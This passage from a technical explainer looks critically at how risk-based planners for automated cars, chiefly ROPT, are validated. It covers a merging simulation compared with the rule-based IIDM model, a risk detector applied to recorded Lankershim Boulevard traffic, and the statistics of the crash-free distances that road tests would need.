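The escape rate complicates this calculation because it gives less weight to harm and distance the later they occur. If the car gains distance early in the plan and the danger comes 4 seconds later, an escape rate of 0.25 per second reduces the weight of the danger relative to the gain, so the planner accepts 2.7 times as many crashes per kilometre gained as the simple formula predicts. With the rate of 0.33 from the Lankershim Boulevard study, it accepts 3.8 times as many.

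In the stop-line example, the two discounts nearly cancel, because they leave about a third of the distance gained and about a third of the expected damage. They may not cancel in other manoeuvres, so engineers should also calculate both quantities without escapes, which gives the crash rate if everyone moves as predicted.

Other drivers will often brake in time, so the real crash rate should be lower than the implied crash rate if the predictions are otherwise sound. How much lower depends on how often they do, which a hand-set escape rate does not measure. The implied rate is therefore only a rough check that can reveal a travel reward a hundred times too high, but not one twice too high.

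### Varying the parameters in simulation

A more demanding check is to vary one parameter over a wide range and see whether the car's behaviour changes as expected. Puphal and colleagues did this in their 2018 merging study by varying the travel reward for a car at the stop line.

The average interval between cars on the main road ranged from 2 to 5 seconds. Each interval came from a Poisson distribution, with a random shift of up to half a second either way. With an average of 2 seconds, only about one interval in seven is 4 seconds or longer before the shift, so the planner's car often has to let several gaps pass. With an average of 5 seconds, almost three quarters of the intervals are at least 4 seconds before the shift.

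They ran about 200 simulations for each combination of traffic and driving style. They counted the gaps that the ego vehicle missed, measured the gap it took, and recorded the vehicle's smallest distances to the cars in front and behind after it passed the stop line.

#### The rule-based comparison model

They compared ROPT with a model based on rules, the Intersection Intelligent Driver Model (IIDM). It extends the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a following car's acceleration to

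a × (1 − (v/v_c)^δ) − a × ((d₀ + vT)/d + v(v − v_l)/(2d√(ab)))²

The first term accelerates the car towards its cruising speed v_c, and the second slows it down as the distance d to the car ahead shrinks. The car's own speed is v, the speed of the car ahead is v_l, the maximum acceleration is a, the desired braking is b, the minimum distance is d₀ and the desired time headway is T. The exponent δ sets how quickly the acceleration falls as the car nears its cruising speed. Puphal and colleagues lower v_c in a bend to the highest speed that keeps the lateral acceleration within its limit.

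To decide whether to enter the junction, the model places an imaginary copy of the ego vehicle on the main road, as far from the junction as the real car is. It then calculates how the ego vehicle and the car behind it would accelerate there. The ego vehicle goes if

(its own gain in acceleration) + p × (the change for the car behind) > a fixed threshold

where p is a politeness factor, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 4. Suppose entering lets the ego vehicle accelerate at 1.5 m/s² instead of standing still but forces the other car to brake at 1 m/s². With p = 0.5 the sum is 1.0, so the car goes if the threshold is 0.2. With p = 4 the sum is −2.5, and it waits. A second rule forbids entering if the car behind would have to brake too hard.

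#### Results of the merging study

The rule-based model crashed or nearly crashed (less than 1 metre between two cars) in 37% of runs. ROPT never came closer than 15 metres to the car behind, whatever the traffic or the travel reward.

The rule-based model failed because it checked its rules only for the present moment. The ego vehicle would start to merge, but the bend then kept it too slow to pull ahead of the approaching car. A moment later the rules no longer allowed the merge, so the ego vehicle braked, sometimes stopping in the path of traffic.

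Puphal and colleagues then added prediction to the rule-based model. The new version predicted the other cars' motion at constant speed, as ROPT does, and started a merge only if both rules held at every predicted step.

| Result | Rule-based model | Rule-based model with prediction | ROPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes or near crashes | 37% of runs | None | None |
| Smallest distance to the car behind | 0 m | About 14 m | More than 15 m |
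| Effect of the driving-style setting | Changes the gaps it accepts | Changes only the distance behind | Changes the distances in front and behind |

Prediction was therefore enough to prevent the crashes, without including risk in a cost function. The version with prediction also missed about as many gaps as ROPT and took gaps of similar size. The comparison with the original rules gives little evidence about ROPT's cost function, because those rules didn't consider how the merge would develop.

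The two planners still differ in how they use a gap. The rule-based model with prediction always kept about 7 metres to the car in front, while ROPT adjusted its distance to both the car in front and the car behind. Puphal and colleagues count this as an advantage for ROPT, because the car in front is easier to deal with than the one behind. That argument would favour leaving more room behind. But they write in their discussion that ROPT leaves more room in front, and in their conclusion that it divides the risk evenly.

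#### What the travel reward changed

A higher travel reward made the car accept smaller gaps, which confirms that the term has the right sign.

Realistic gaps don't confirm the value of the travel reward, because the average accepted gap stayed between 4 and 7 seconds while the reward changed by a factor of 100. Behaviour changes so little because the collision score falls steeply with distance. With the position uncertainties from the Lankershim Boulevard study, the score for two cars travelling at 10 metres per second, predicted 5 seconds ahead, is a hundred times lower if they will be 29 metres apart than if they will be 15 metres apart. A hundredfold change in the travel reward can therefore correspond to a difference of only 14 metres, or 1.4 seconds at that speed. This means a planner can accept realistic gaps even if its travel reward implies an unacceptable crash rate.

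The program also received every car's exact position and speed without delay, and the traffic always moved as ROPT predicted, so the study couldn't show whether the position uncertainty was large enough for real sensors and drivers. Puphal and colleagues suggest adding noisy and late detections, and a delay between the pedal and the car's response. Their later crossing tests at least included drivers who changed speed or ignored the ego vehicle.

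Engineers can vary the other parameters in the same way. Puphal and colleagues varied c, which sets how fast the position uncertainty grows. Raising c made ROPT keep longer distances, and they checked that these distances were reasonable at various speeds in car-following and at intersections.

### Comparing the predictions with recorded traffic

The Lankershim Boulevard study tested ROPT's risk calculation without the planner. Its program, the Risk Spot Detector, goes through the recorded traffic in 0.1-second steps, treats each car in turn as the ego vehicle, and calculates the risk over the next 12 seconds. It gives every accident the same severity, so the result is meant to be a probability.

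The video system used for the recording located cars to within 0.6 metres in one direction and 1.2 in the other, so an uncertainty of 0.67 metres in a car's present position is the right order of magnitude. The value of 0.1 for c also looks plausible. Accelerations in the data had a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². An acceleration of that size lasting 3 seconds changes a car's speed by 1.2 metres per second, which is a tenth of the moving cars' typical speed of 12 metres per second.

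This agreement depends on how the researchers processed the data. They say they smoothed the accelerations over 80 seconds, which would erase almost every braking manoeuvre. They may have meant 80 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 8 seconds in total, but even that would hide much of a hard stop. The true spread of accelerations is therefore probably larger, and c may be too small.

Checking how often large errors occur would be a stricter test. If the bell curves are right, a car should be more than four standard deviations from its predicted position only about once in 16,000 predictions. But ordinary braking to a stop can cause an error that large, and drivers do this at every red light. Engineers could count such errors in a few minutes of recorded traffic. A bell curve that fits the average error can badly underestimate how often large errors occur, and close encounters often depend on those large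 errors.

#### The map of risky places

Puphal and colleagues sorted the detector's readings into four levels, from "dangerous" to "noticeable", as they had for time headway and time-to-collision (TTC). They marked each place on a map with the highest level that occurred there. About 60% of the readings fell below all four levels.

When the Risk Spot Detector was applied only to the car in front, it found both dangers that the simpler measures had found separately. It mostly assigned the highest risk level to approaching a slow or standing car near an intersection, and it assigned the lower two levels to tailgating at higher speed. When it was applied to every car within 50 metres, the highest risk level mostly contained cars standing in a queue while another car approached quickly from behind.

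The most dangerous places were then concentrated in smaller areas near the intersections. Puphal and colleagues conclude that the detector is more selective and has fewer false alarms than headway and TTC. The recording contained no accidents, though, so they could not tell a false alarm from a correct one. Standing cars also make the map look more concentrated, because a car that waits 30 seconds produces 300 readings in one place.

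The detector also used information that a planner on the road lacks. The researchers used each car's actual route as its predicted path, so the predictions already included any turns and lane changes. Only the speeds were uncertain.

The recording allows a check on the size of the risk values. For the car in front, the "dangerous" level ran from 0.39 to 1. If ten of the roughly 1,000 cars each had one independent encounter with a real accident probability of 0.39, the chance of seeing no accident would be only 0.7%. The values are therefore almost certainly far too high to be accident probabilities, although they may still rank situations correctly. Puphal and colleagues call the risks hypothetical because the drivers always avoided the danger. They suggest comparing the map with a map of real accidents, which would at least test the ranking. The earlier test on German crash data included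 only a handful of real collisions.

### Driving on real roads

Driving a real car tests things that recordings and simulations leave out, such as late detections, errors in the map and the response of the brakes. In *Automated Driving in Complex Real-World Scenarios*, Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) presented a risk-based planning framework meant for such driving. The group included most of ROPT's developers. In the same year, Puphal and colleagues wrote in their paper on lane-change warnings that nobody had yet demonstrated the theoretical risks in real-world environments. They began to do so with a test car. In his thesis, Puphal presents the warning systems as evidence that the method works in real time.

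Such drives can show that the program is fast enough, that its plans stay stable despite sensor noise, and that the car doesn't brake for no reason. Accidents are too rare for the drives to show that the accident probability is low.

If a car completes n independent trials without a crash, the true crash probability could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. In one setting of the 2018 study, the car completed 200 merges without a crash, so the true probability could be as high as about 1.5% per merge. To confirm that the probability is below 1 in 200,000, the highest chance accepted at 10 euros per kilometre in the example above, engineers would need about 600,000 merges without a crash.

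To show in road tests that it is in fewer police-reported crashes than the average American vehicle, a car would have to drive about 1.5 million kilometres without one. For fatal crashes, which happened once per 146 million kilometres in 2024, it would have to drive about 440 million kilometres without one. That would take a single car 1,000 years, driving day and night at 50 km/h. If engineers then changed the escape rate or the travel reward, the car would drive differently and they would have to start the test again.

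In *Virtual Reference for the Safety of Automated Vehicles*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues conclude that field tests alone can't prove that automated driving is safer than today's traffic, and that simulation has become essential. They add that a simulation still needs data on human drivers as a reference.

A computer can simulate 600,000 merges, but the result applies only to the simulated traffic. If every other car keeps its speed and the sensors are perfect, ROPT's prediction is always right, so even a million crash-free merges would not test what happens when it is wrong. The crash rate in a simulation depends on how often its drivers brake suddenly, look away or pull out without warning, and engineers have to estimate those frequencies from rare events in real traffic.

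Dangerous situations are extremely rare even in large driving datasets. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) presents a program that learns from records of human crashes and generates new scenarios with a chosen type and level of risk, so engineers can test a planner in thousands of difficult encounters. To turn the results into a crash rate per kilometre, they would still have to know how often each kind of encounter occurs on the road.

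Engineers can also measure events that are more common than crashes. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that the cost functions of planners for dense traffic can't be read as collision probabilities. Its planner instead limits how often the car may violate a safety envelope, a set of safe distances around it. A few hundred encounters are enough to check such a limit. If the car violates the envelope in 20 of 400 encounters, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Converting that into a crash rate would require knowing what fraction of violations lead to a crash, which is hard to estimate because crashes are rare.
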